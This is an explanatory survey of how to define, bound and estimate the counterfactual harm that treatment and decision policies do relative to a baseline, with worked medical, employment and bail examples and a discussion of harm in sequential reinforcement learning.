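# Ranking decision policies by the harm they do, and improving safely on a baseline policy

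## What does it mean for a decision policy to harm someone?

A decision policy is a rule that turns the facts of a case into an action. Examples include a hospital protocol that assigns a drug by age and blood pressure, and a formula that allots places on a job-training scheme. A policy can fix either the action itself or only the probability of each action. A doctor who prescribes a drug to about seven in ten patients of a certain kind is following a policy of the second type. A policy is usually written π. When someone proposes a new policy, some rule or habit is usually already in use, and this is called the baseline policy, π0.

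There are two ways to compare a new policy with the baseline. The first is to compare their average results, as most research on learning policies from data does. The second is to count the people who would do worse under the new policy than under the baseline. A new policy can have a better average result and still leave many people worse off.

### Potential outcomes and records of past decisions

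A hospital ward treats one kind of infection. For each patient, the doctors record some features, x, such as age and severity at admission. They then choose between two actions, drug or no drug, and later record an outcome, Y, scored so that higher is better. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, but the doctors see only one of them. The value of a policy is the average outcome the ward would get if the doctors followed that policy for every patient. The average treatment effect given features is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) among patients with the same x. If the doctors care only about the average outcome, their best policy is to give the drug wherever that mean is positive.

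Suppose the ward wants a better protocol but will not experiment on new patients. It must rely on its files, which record the features, action and outcome of every past patient. Learning a policy from a fixed record like this is called offline, or batch, learning, and it depends on two conditions.

One condition is no hidden confounding, meaning that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who looked frail but did not record frailty, patients on the drug would die more often than others with the same recorded features, and the drug would look worse than it is. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns treatment at random.

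The other condition is overlap. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, require the past policy to have sometimes taken, in similar cases, every action that the new policy may take. If the ward never gave the drug to anyone over 80, its files hold no evidence about what the drug does at that age. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, require a minimum probability for every treatment at every combination of features, which is a stronger condition. They note that this minimum can be very small in practice, as with vasopressor therapy (drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure), where the records contain far fewer treated patients than untreated ones.

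Many decisions come in series. Each morning, a patient in intensive care is in some state and the doctor acts. If the next morning's state depends only on today's state and action, the series is a Markov decision process. Each step brings a reward, and the sum of the rewards is the return. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, usually shrinks the later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on each of three days gives a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The value of a policy is its expected return. Harm is easiest to see in a one-off decision, where the return is just the outcome.

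### Harm, benefit and the average

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, describe a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. If that amount is one unit, the average change is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 units, so a policy that maximises the average treats the whole group and leaves 40% of them worse off than they would be without treatment. The example depends on there being no recorded feature that distinguishes the people helped from the people harmed. If there were one, a better policy would treat only those who benefit.

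A general definition comes from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*. They begin with an idea from moral philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" has to mean something definite before anyone can calculate, so they compare the action with a stated alternative, which they call the default action. Another name for it is the reference action. Write a for the action taken and a' for the reference action, and let Y measure how well off the person is. Then:

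expected harm = the average of max{0, Y(a') − Y(a)}

expected benefit = the average of max{0, Y(a) − Y(a')}

The maximum counts people who do not lose as zero, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) call the first quantity the harm value and also use the harm rate, HR(x; a, a'), which is the share of people with features x whose outcome under a would be worse than under a'. For a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, the two are equal because every loss has size one. For other outcomes they can differ. If the 40% in Jin and Egami's example lost two units each, the harm rate would still be 0.4, but the harm value would be 0.8 and the average effect would turn negative.

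Richens and colleagues then prove a short and useful result. Take one person and let d be her outcome under a minus her outcome under a'. Whatever the sign of d, max{0, d} − max{0, −d} = d. Averaging over everybody gives

expected gain = expected benefit − expected harm.

In the 60/40 example, the average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the benefit minus the harm. Adding the same amount to both leaves the average unchanged, so a decision maker who looks only at the average will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

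Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. With either treatment, 80% survive (for treatment 1, the 60% plus half of the remaining 40%). Counting harm also requires knowing which patients would have survived untreated. The example assumes that the ability to survive untreated, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 are independent.

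| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of treatment (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of treatment (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Net gain in survivors | 30 | 30 |

Giving everyone treatment 1 and giving everyone treatment 2 are policies with the same value, but only the second kills people who would have lived. The figure of 10 depends on the independence assumption. If every allergic patient would have died of the disease anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody and its survival rate would still be 80%, so survival rates alone are not enough to measure harm.

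A treatment can also have the same average effect in two groups but harm more people in one of them. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, retell a much-debated example from Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment cuts deaths by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms none of the women, but among the men it saves 49% and kills 21%. Treating a thousand people of either sex would save a net 280 lives, but treating a thousand men would kill 210 of them.

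Harm differs from risk, in the sense of variable outcomes, because it includes only losses relative to the reference action. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an investor, Alice, expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her automated assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It scales the investment if the penalty is low and cancels it if the penalty is high. Yet the trade is the only option certain to leave Alice better off than if the assistant had left her money alone. Variance includes the market's swings, which would have happened anyway.

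Avoiding harm may sometimes require giving up very little average benefit. Richens and colleagues studied a dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, taken from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, and measured harm against a dose of zero. In this model, lowering the dose from the one with the best average effect could halve the expected harm for a 0.2% loss of effect, and cut it by 90% for a 2% loss. These figures depend on the assumption that a single random draw sets how far a patient departs from the average at every dose, which cannot be tested with trials that give each patient only one dose.

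### Harmful compared with what?

Everything so far has used "no treatment" (or "leave it alone") as the reference action. Other choices give other answers. Working through the same imaginary disease, with the same independent traits, gives the number of patients in 100 who die under each action but would have survived under the reference:

| Action taken | Against no treatment | Against treatment 1 | Against treatment 2 |
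|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment, but it harms 16 in 100 people compared with treatment 2. Doing nothing is also harmless or very harmful, depending on which option it is compared with.

This matches the way people talk about harm. Suppose a patient dies untreated. If the person who failed to treat him was a bystander with no duty of care, the natural reference is no treatment, so the bystander did him no harm, though we may still think badly of the bystander. If it was a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the natural reference is treatment 1. Given that the patient died untreated, he would have had a 60% chance of surviving with treatment 1, so the doctor's omission carries an expected harm of 0.6.

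One objection is that this lets the analyst decide the answer by choosing the reference action. Richens and colleagues accept that their definition does not pick the reference action. They compare it to the control arm of a trial, because a drug's effectiveness can only be measured against some alternative. A rival account by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, as Richens and colleagues describe it, tries to avoid a fixed reference action by considering every alternative the decision maker had. On that account, treatment 1 counts as harmful because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2. That may be the right standard for a doctor who can tell which patients those are, but it is a strange one for a drug that has never made anyone worse off than no drug. Stating the reference action openly seems less bad.

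When we are deciding whether to replace a policy, the obvious reference for measuring harm is the policy in use. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) measures harm against the existing standard of care when there are several treatments. Li and colleagues extend this idea to whole policies. They define policy-relative harm as the harm rate of the new policy's action, measured against the action the baseline would take in the same state. If a ward's old protocol gave a drug to patients under 60 and the new one gives it to everybody, only patients of 60 and over can add to the harm count, because younger patients get the same drug under both protocols.

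### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers call a new policy "safe" in two senses, as Jin and Egami note in their review of earlier work. The first is that the policy's average return is no lower than the baseline's. Methods for "safe policy improvement" aim to guarantee this with high probability, up to a stated margin. The second is that few individuals end up worse off. Jin and Egami's own method gives this second kind of guarantee. It keeps the chance that a new person does worse under the policy than with no treatment below a chosen level α, so among 1,000 new people the expected number harmed is at most 1,000α. Sawant and Stensrud make the same distinction, using the terms "interventionist harm" for a fall in average utility and "counterfactual harm" for some individuals doing worse.

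A policy can be safe in either sense and unsafe in the other. Suppose the baseline is no treatment and the highest acceptable harm rate is 10%. Treating everyone in the 60/40 example raises the average by 0.2 units, so it passes the first test, but it fails the second because its harm rate is 40%. Now suppose a drug improves 95 patients in 100 by one point on a quality-of-life scale and lowers the other five by 40 points each. Giving it to everyone passes the second test, with a harm rate of 5%, but fails the first, because the average change is (95 − 200)/100 = −1.05 points.

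In the decomposition, expected benefit is never negative, so the average can fall by no more than the harm value. Limiting the harm value therefore also limits the damage to the average. Limiting the harm rate does so only if there is a ceiling on how much any one person can lose, as there is with survival. Keeping the average at or above the baseline's does not in turn limit harm, because it only requires benefits to be at least as large as harms, and both could be very large.

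Both senses also assume the baseline is safe when we measure policies against it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes this criticism of safe policy improvement, which guarantees only that a new policy will do about as well as one assumed to be safe. Suppose a hospital already gives treatment 2 to all its patients. Continuing to do so is perfectly safe in both senses, although 10 patients in 100 die who would have lived untreated. Switching to treatment 1 would prevent those deaths and leave the survival rate at 80%. But measured against the hospital's current policy, the switch harms 16 patients in 100, so a 10% limit on policy-relative harm would forbid it.

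## How can a harm rate be estimated when each person gets only one action?

The examples so far counted harm among imaginary patients, for whom we could stipulate the outcome under every action. For real patients, even a perfect randomised trial gives only the survival rate under each action. The example of treatment 2 showed that those rates are not enough to measure harm, but they do limit how large or small the harm rate can be.

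### What a trial leaves open

In *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) discuss Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, 31% of the control group died within 28 days, and the death rate on the drug was 6 percentage points lower. The US regulator approved the drug in 2001. Critics pointed to a 1.5-point rise in serious bleeding, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011 after further evidence came in.

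How many patients could the drug have killed who would have lived without it? Write p0 for the survival rate without the drug and p1 for the rate with it, so that p0 = 0.69 and p1 = 0.75. Let h be the harm rate, the share of patients who would survive untreated but die on the drug. The other patients are of three kinds, and their shares follow from h:

- survive either way: p0 − h
- survive only with the drug: p1 − p0 + h
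- die either way: 1 − p1 − h

The trial supplies p0 and p1 but nothing that pins down h. All we know is that no share can be negative, which gives

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

The upper limit makes sense on its own terms: the drug can only kill people who would have survived without it, and it cannot kill more people than die on it. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For the sepsis trial they run from 0 to 25%, and every value in between fits the trial equally well. Three of the possibilities, rounded to whole patients, look like this:

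| Out of 100 patients | Least harm | Unrelated outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 69 | 52 | 44 |
| Survive only with the drug | 6 | 23 | 31 |
| Die only because of the drug | 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Die either way | 25 | 8 | 0 |

In every column, 69 patients survive untreated and 75 survive on the drug. The columns differ only in the coupling, which is how patients' untreated outcomes are paired with their outcomes on the drug. In the middle column, knowing that a patient would survive untreated doesn't help predict whether she would survive on the drug.

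### How recorded features narrow the range

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the tightest limits that the data allow when there are recorded features x. He applies the bounds separately to the people who share each value of x and then averages over everybody:

harm rate ≥ the average of max(0, p0(x) − p1(x))

harm rate ≤ the average of min(p0(x), 1 − p1(x))

Suppose, as an invented refinement of the sepsis trial, that doctors had recorded severity at admission and that half the patients were less ill.

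| Patients | p0 | p1 | Harm at least | Harm at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill (half) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| More ill (half) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Everyone, using severity | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Everyone, ignoring severity | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

With severity recorded, we can be sure that the drug harms at least 3% of patients, because it lowers survival among the less ill. The more ill patients add nothing to this lower limit, because a group adds to it only when the average treatment effect in that group is negative. So if the average effect is zero or positive at every value of the features, the lower limit is zero, and nobody can prove from the trial that the treatment harmed anyone.

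If a ward gives the drug only where the average effect is positive, the lower limit on its harm rate is zero by construction. Wu and colleagues observe that the lower limit is uninformative in just the cases where doctors would normally treat. A lower limit of zero is not evidence of safety, because the drug could still kill as many as 40% of the more ill patients in the table.

Better features help mainly by making outcomes more predictable. In a simulation by Kallus, the range of possible harm rates shrank from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the features came to predict the outcomes perfectly. He also proves that, without further assumptions, the data determine how many people a change of policy harms only if, for practically every value of the features, the two policies take the same action or the outcome of one of the two actions is certain.

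Kallus's real-data example is an experiment in France in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they were back in work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the employment rate, and without features the lower limit on harm was zero. Although the features recorded before the programme began were not very informative, using them raised both the lower limit and its lower confidence limit above zero. Some jobseekers must therefore lose from the switch, but the harmed individuals cannot be identified. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative.

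#### Estimating the limits

In practice p0(x) and p1(x) are estimates, and taking the maximum or minimum of noisy estimates can distort the answer. Kallus deals with this by dividing the records into several parts. For each part, the analyst uses the remaining records to fit models of the success rate under each action and of e(x), the chance of treatment given the features. In a trial, the designers already know e(x). The analyst also estimates whether p1(x) − p0(x) is negative, in which case the person adds to the lower limit, and whether p0(x) + p1(x) exceeds 1, which determines which of the two terms in the upper limit is smaller.

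Each person's predicted success rate then gets a correction based on what really happened. With A = 1 for treated people and A = 0 for the others, the corrected version of the untreated rate is

p0(x) + (1 − A)(Y − p0(x)) / (1 − e(x)),

and there is a matching expression for the treated rate. If the model of p0(x) is wrong, the correction cancels the error on average, provided e(x) is right. The average of the corrected values estimates the limit, and their spread gives a confidence interval.

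If the analyst picks the wrong term for some people, the upper limit will be too high or the lower limit too low, which makes the range wider than necessary. Apart from sampling error, the range still contains the true harm rate as long as either the treatment probabilities or the success rates are accurate. With observational records instead of a trial, this also requires overlap and no hidden confounding.

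### Assumptions about how outcomes go together

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the coupling. The boldest is monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. It sets the harm rate to zero, so it is of little use for estimating harm. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, since one group with a negative average effect is enough, as in the French experiment, but data with only one outcome per person can't confirm it.

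A milder assumption is that the two potential outcomes have a correlation, ρ, of zero or more among people with the same features. This often makes sense in medicine, because a patient in robust health is more likely to survive with or without a drug. Wu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no outcome the correlation is all that is missing. Once we know it, the harm rate among people with given features follows:

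HR = p0(1 − p1) − ρ √[p0(1 − p0) p1(1 − p1)].

A non-negative correlation therefore caps the harm rate at p0(1 − p1). A correlation of exactly zero makes it equal to p0(1 − p1), and several earlier methods assumed just that. For the sepsis trial without features, the various assumptions give:

| Assumption | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 25% |
| Correlation zero or more | 0 to 17% |
| Correlation between 0.3 and 0.8 | 1% to 11% |
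| Correlation zero | 17% |
| Monotonicity | 0 |

The data cannot determine the sensitivity parameter ρ, so the analyst varies it and reports how the harm rate changes. The analyst could instead limit the odds ratio between the two potential outcomes, which Scauda and colleagues list among the existing sensitivity analyses. This odds ratio is the odds of surviving on the drug for people who would survive untreated, divided by the same odds for people who would not. In the sepsis trial, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 11 and a harm rate of about 7%.

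In the row for correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, the lower limit on the harm rate is above zero, although the drug saves lives on average. Wu and colleagues call this paradoxical and work out when it happens. A treatment that helps on average must still harm somebody whenever the correlation is below 1/√OR, where OR is the odds of success with the treatment divided by the odds without it. In the sepsis trial, OR is about 1.35 and the threshold is about 0.86. If OR is 1.01, the threshold is 0.995, so almost any upper limit on the correlation implies that the treatment harms somebody.

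We should be careful with that result, because the harm in such a calculation comes from the expert's ceiling on the correlation and is only as credible as the expert's reasons for that ceiling. A pill that does nothing leaves every patient's outcome unchanged, so its correlation is exactly 1 and its harm rate is zero. Anyone who puts the correlation below 1 has already assumed that the treatment changes some people's outcomes, and if its average effect is tiny, its benefits and harms must nearly cancel out.

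### Bringing in more data

Several trials of the same treatment can sometimes do what one cannot. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, assume that the treatment acts in the same way everywhere once we know how a person would fare untreated. Let u be the share of would-be survivors who also survive on the drug, and v the share of would-be deaths that the drug prevents. Both must be the same in every trial, though the survival rates may differ. Suppose survival is 60% untreated and 70% treated in one trial, and 40% and 60% in another. Then

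0.6u + 0.4v = 0.7

0.4u + 0.6v = 0.6

and the only solution is u = 0.9 and v = 0.4. The drug kills a tenth of the people who would have survived without it, so the harm rate is 6% in the first trial and 4% in the second. From the first trial alone we could have said only that it lay between 0 and 30%.

The method needs control groups with different survival rates, and it becomes unreliable when the rates are close. Splitting one trial in two does not help, because both halves have the same underlying rates. A third trial can test the assumption. If 80% of its control group survives, the equations predict 80% survival on the drug as well. A clearly different result would count against the assumption, but a matching result would not prove it.

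Wu and Mao list ways in which the assumption that u is the same in both trials could fail, such as differences between trials in adherence, supportive care or the version of the treatment. It could also fail because the people who would survive untreated range from those in excellent health to those who would barely survive. If one trial recruits healthier patients, more of them will survive untreated, but those survivors may also tolerate the drug better, in which case u differs between the trials.

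People's own choices provide more information. Suppose that in a trial 50% survive untreated and 60% survive on a drug, which allows a harm rate anywhere from 0 to 40%. Outside the trial, half of similar patients choose the drug, and 90% of them survive. Of the half who refuse it, 80% survive. The trial's 60% survival rate on the drug implies that only 30% of the refusers would survive if they took it, because (90% + 30%)/2 = 60%. Similarly, the 50% survival rate without the drug implies that only 20% of the choosers would survive untreated.

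We now have survival rates with and without the drug for both groups, so we can apply the bounds to each group. The drug harms at most 10% of choosers but between 50% and 70% of refusers, so the overall harm rate is between 25% and 40%. In this example, a drug that helps on average kills at least a quarter of the people forced to take it. The calculation assumes that the trial and the outside records describe the same kind of people, and that the drug works the same whether a patient chooses it or a researcher assigns it. If the calculation is right, one remedy is to ask patients what they would choose and use their answer as another feature.

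Mueller and Pearl's figures for women and men, in the previous section, also depend on combining a trial with non-experimental data. Scauda and colleagues say the example is peculiar because its data give exact harm rates, which real data rarely do. Assuming a non-negative correlation between potential outcomes would also rule out the example's figures for men. With 49% of men saved and 21% harmed, the correlation is negative however the other 30% divide between those who would survive either way and those who would die either way.

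### Outcomes with more than two values

When outcomes have several grades, a trial can prove harm even if the average does not fall. Sawant and Stensrud imagine a tuberculosis trial in which a sixth of untreated patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. Nobody dies on strong antibiotics. Half the patients are cured with some side effects, and the other half develop an infection resistant to the antibiotics, which is worse than a latent infection but better than death.

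The treatment harms everyone in the resistant half except those who would otherwise have died, who make up at most a sixth of all patients. The harm rate is therefore between 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 and 1/2. Yet if we score the six possible outcomes from 1 for the worst to 6 for the best, the average is 3.5 with or without treatment. If a cure scored slightly higher, the average would be better with antibiotics, but the harm rate would not change. The rule that harm cannot be proved where treatment helps on average therefore holds only for yes-or-no outcomes.

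For a measured outcome such as blood pressure or income, Li and colleagues use a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. With the common Gaussian copula, the harm rate of action a against reference action a' is

HR(x; a, a') = Φ((r(x, a') − r(x, a)) / σ),

σ = √[σ(x, a)² + σ(x, a')² − 2ρ σ(x, a) σ(x, a')],

where r is the mean outcome under each action, σ(x, a) and σ(x, a') are the standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If both outcomes follow a normal distribution, so does the difference between them. Its standard deviation is σ, and the formula gives the chance that it falls below zero.

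If the mean outcome is 1.0 under a and 0.8 under a', each with a standard deviation of 0.5, then at ρ = 0, σ is about 0.71 and the harm rate is Φ(−0.28), or about 0.39. The harm rate falls to about 0.34 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.19 at ρ = 0.9. The same data are consistent with the better action harming about two people in five or fewer than one in five. Li and colleagues advise analysts to vary ρ over a plausible range instead of trusting a single value.

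Even that understates the uncertainty, because the Gaussian shape is an assumption too. In this example, the harm rate reaches only 0.42 when ρ is −1, the lowest possible correlation. But Kallus's limits for outcomes of any kind allow a rate of up to about 0.84 with the same two distributions. A rate that high would require most people to lose a little and a few to gain a lot. This may be far-fetched for a particular treatment, but varying ρ in the formula leaves the possibility out.

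The formula also gives the wrong answer when an action is compared with itself. The means are equal, so the numerator is zero, but σ is still positive if ρ is below 1, and the formula gives Φ(0), or one half. The true harm rate is zero, because nobody can do worse under an action than under that same action. A new policy often assigns most people the same action as the baseline, so software that applied the formula to everyone would report a harm rate of one half for people whose action hadn't changed. The analyst has to set the harm rate to zero wherever the two actions are the same.

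### Comparing policies when the harm itself is unknown

Choosing between two policies may not require knowing the harm rate of either. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) studies losses that can depend on all of a person's potential outcomes, including the ones that never happen. The paper calls the average loss under a policy its counterfactual risk.

Suppose we count a loss of one for each sepsis patient who dies but would have lived under the other action. If everyone gets the drug, the loss per 100 patients is the number it kills, which is between 0 and 25. If nobody gets it, the loss is the number it would have saved, which is always 6 more than the number it would have killed, so between 6 and 31. We don't know either total, but we know that treating everyone leads to exactly 6 fewer losses per 100 patients.

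Koch and Imai prove exactly when this works, given no hidden confounding and overlap. The data determine the difference in risk between every pair of policies if and only if the loss from decision d is additive, meaning that it has the form

loss(d) = c(Y(0), Y(1), …) + w0(d, Y(0)) + w1(d, Y(1)) + …

Each w term involves only one potential outcome, and a trial determines the distribution of each potential outcome. The term c may combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it does not depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare policies. In the sepsis example, c is −Y(0)Y(1), w0 is Y(0) if the patient gets the drug, and w1 is Y(1) if she does not. The data determine the risk of each policy, and not only the differences in risk between policies, if and only if the loss can be written without c.

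Many people think killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. If we count each death caused by the drug as two losses, the loss is 2h from treating everyone and h + 0.06 from treating nobody, a difference of h − 0.06. Treating everyone is therefore better if the drug kills fewer than 6 patients in 100 and worse if it kills more. The trial data are consistent with any number from 0 to 25, so they can't determine which policy is better. Koch and Imai show that this problem arises whenever harm and benefit are weighted unequally. Statisticians disagree about whether decisions should depend on a quantity that data cannot determine.

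With only two actions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss, which depends only on the action taken and the outcome that follows. With three or more actions, some additive losses have no such equivalent. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrested person, impose supervision or order detention until trial, and detention is assumed to prevent any new crime. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. That regret fits the additive form because it depends on a single potential outcome, but no ordinary loss can represent it.

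The judge may also want an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. The data alone cannot show how common such cases are, because we see what each person does under release or under supervision, but not both. If we assume that supervision never causes a crime, the share of people whose crimes supervision would prevent is the crime rate under release minus the crime rate under supervision.

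## How do harm rates for single actions add up to a score for a policy?

A harm rate HR(x; a, a') describes one group of people and one pair of actions. A policy chooses actions for many groups, often many times, and may make some choices at random. To score a policy, we have to decide what to compare each action with and how to add up the results. Different decisions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same policy.

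### Averaging over people and over time

Li and colleagues start from actions that an expert has put in order beforehand, for example by how aggressive they are. For cancer, the order might run from surgery through chemotherapy to conservative medication. Measuring harm against one reference action for everybody, such as medication, gives action-relative harm. Policy-relative harm uses the baseline's action as the reference instead:

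HR(x; π(x), π0(x)).

Weighting each group by its size gives a figure for the whole population. Suppose a ward's old protocol gives a drug only to severe cases and its new protocol gives it to everybody. With invented harm rates, the sum looks like this:

| Patients | Share | Old action | New action | Harm rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | drug | drug | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 30% | no drug | drug | 10% | 3% |
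| Mild | 20% | no drug | drug | 25% | 5% |
| Everyone | 100% | | | | 8% |

The overall harm rate is 8%, but the new protocol harms a quarter of the mild cases. Scauda and colleagues accept that, in their own work, a cap on total harm does not protect every subgroup. The overall rate also depends on how many unaffected people we include. Among patients whose treatment changes, the harm rate is 16%. If the ward also counted outpatients, whom the protocol doesn't affect, the overall rate would fall below 8% although nobody would be better off.

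When decisions come in series, Li and colleagues add up harm rates in the same way as rewards:

J_HR(π) = the average of HR(X0; A0, a') + γ HR(X1; A1, a') + γ² HR(X2; A2, a') + …

Here Xt is a person's state at step t under the policy π, and At is the action π takes in that state. For the policy-relative version, we replace a' with the baseline's action in Xt.

The total can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. With γ = 0.9, a harm rate of 5% at every step gives a total of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, and the highest possible total is 10. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the harm rates, which here is 5%.

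Discounting also gives late harm less weight. If a policy harms 10 patients in 100 on the first day, that adds 0.10 to the total, but the same harm on the eleventh day adds only 0.035. A policy could therefore improve its score by postponing harm. There may be good reasons to discount money, but a death is about as serious if it happens ten days later. For counting harm, it seems better to fix the number of steps and leave out the discount, or to keep γ very close to 1.

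### Surgery once or twice

Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict between outcomes and harm with four imaginary patients, who each face a choice between surgery and medication at each of two steps. All four are in state 1 at the first step and state 2 at the second. Medication is the reference action. The outcomes in the table are totals for the four patients.

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total | Average harm rate |
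|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery at both steps | 18 | 12 | 30 | 1/2 |
| Surgery, then medication | 18 | 11 | 29 | 1/4 |

We can work out from the harm rates how many patients are harmed at each step. Medication can't harm anyone compared with medication, so all the harm under the second policy comes from the first step. Its average of 1/4 over the two steps means that surgery harms half the patients, two of the four, at the first step. Surgery at both steps averages 1/2, so it must also harm two patients at the second step.

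The second operation therefore raises the total by one unit and harms two patients. Whether that is worth it depends on how much weight we give harm. If we subtract β units for every harmful decision, surgery at both steps scores 30 − 4β and surgery followed by medication scores 29 − 2β. Surgery followed by medication is therefore better whenever β is above one half. Li and colleagues base their learning method on this kind of penalty.

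The harm rate doesn't measure how much the harmed patients lose. At the second step, the two harmed patients might lose one unit each while the other two gain three units between them, or they might lose ten units each while the other two gain 21 between them. The totals and the harm rates would be the same in both cases.

It also leaves out whether both operations harm the same two patients. If they do, cancelling the second operation spares these two a second harm but doesn't reduce the number of people harmed. If the second operation harms the other two patients, surgery at both steps harms all four, and cancelling the second operation halves the number of people harmed.

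### Counting losses and measuring their size

The harm value accounts for the size of losses, so it can rank policies differently than the harm rate does. Suppose 10% of people lose one unit each under one policy, and 1% of people lose 20 units each under another. The first policy has the higher harm rate (10% versus 1%), but the second has the higher harm value (0.20 versus 0.10).

The harm value makes sense only if we can compare different people's losses on one scale. A harm rate requires only that we can tell whether each person did better or worse, but it counts a trivial loss as much as a severe one. Suppose two drugs are almost identical, and a patient's outcomes on them differ by a tiny random amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Switching from one drug to the other has a harm rate of one half but a harm value close to zero.

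Li and colleagues give a formula for the harm value under the Gaussian copula. Let d be the mean outcome under a minus the mean outcome under a'. With σ and Φ as in their formula for the harm rate,

harm value = σ φ(d/σ) − d Φ(−d/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The previous section worked out harm rates for mean outcomes of 1.0 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.5. Adding the harm values gives:

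| Correlation ρ | Harm rate | Harm value | Average loss of those who lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the harm rate falls by about half and the harm value falls by almost nine-tenths. The harm value falls more because it reflects the size of losses as well as their frequency, and a higher correlation reduces both. In this example, the harm value therefore depends even more heavily on the untestable ρ than the harm rate does.

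### The same people or different people

The question of who loses becomes more important over many steps. Suppose a policy has a harm rate of 5% at each of 20 steps. Without discounting, the total is 20 × 0.05 = 1, or one harmful decision per person on average. At least three very different situations fit that total:

| Who loses at each step | People ever harmed, out of 100 | Harmful decisions per harmed person |
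|---|---|---|
| The same five people | 5 | 20 |
| A fresh random 5% | 64 | 1.6 |
| Each person exactly once | 100 | 1 |

The middle row is calculated from the chance of avoiding harm 20 times in a row, which is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

J_HR gives all three situations the same score. Some people would prefer to spread harm thinly and others to harm as few people as possible, but the total doesn't show which of these a policy does. The copula that Li and colleagues use doesn't show it either, because it links one person's outcomes under two actions at a single step and doesn't specify how losses at different steps are related. If frailty causes the losses but isn't in the recorded state, the same people will probably lose repeatedly.

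### Losses that appear later

Measuring harm step by step can also miss a loss completely. Suppose the baseline policy's action gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 5. A new policy's action gives an immediate reward of 2 but leads to a state worth 0, whatever action is taken there.

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| New policy | 2 | 0 | 2 |

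At the first step, the new policy yields more than the baseline, so nobody counts as harmed. At the second step, everyone is in the bad state, where the baseline's action would also yield 0, so again nobody counts as harmed. The policy-relative harm is zero at both steps, although every person ends up four units worse off.

The harm rate at the second step compares two actions in the state the new policy has reached, but it doesn't compare that state with the one the baseline would have reached.

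In this example, anyone who checked the average return would reject the new policy, but the average return can also be higher for a harmful policy. Suppose the new action again gives a reward of 2 now, then leads 60% of people to a state worth 10 and 40% to a state worth 0. The average return is 2 + 6 = 8, which is higher than the baseline's 6, and step-by-step harm is still zero. A score that subtracts a penalty for step-by-step harm from the average return would rank the new policy above the baseline however large the penalty, even though 40% of people get 2 instead of 6.

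The harm rate for a single step can also overstate harm. An operation might give a reward of 0 now instead of 1 but lead to a state worth 8 instead of 5. Everybody gains two units overall, yet the harm rate at the first step is 100%.

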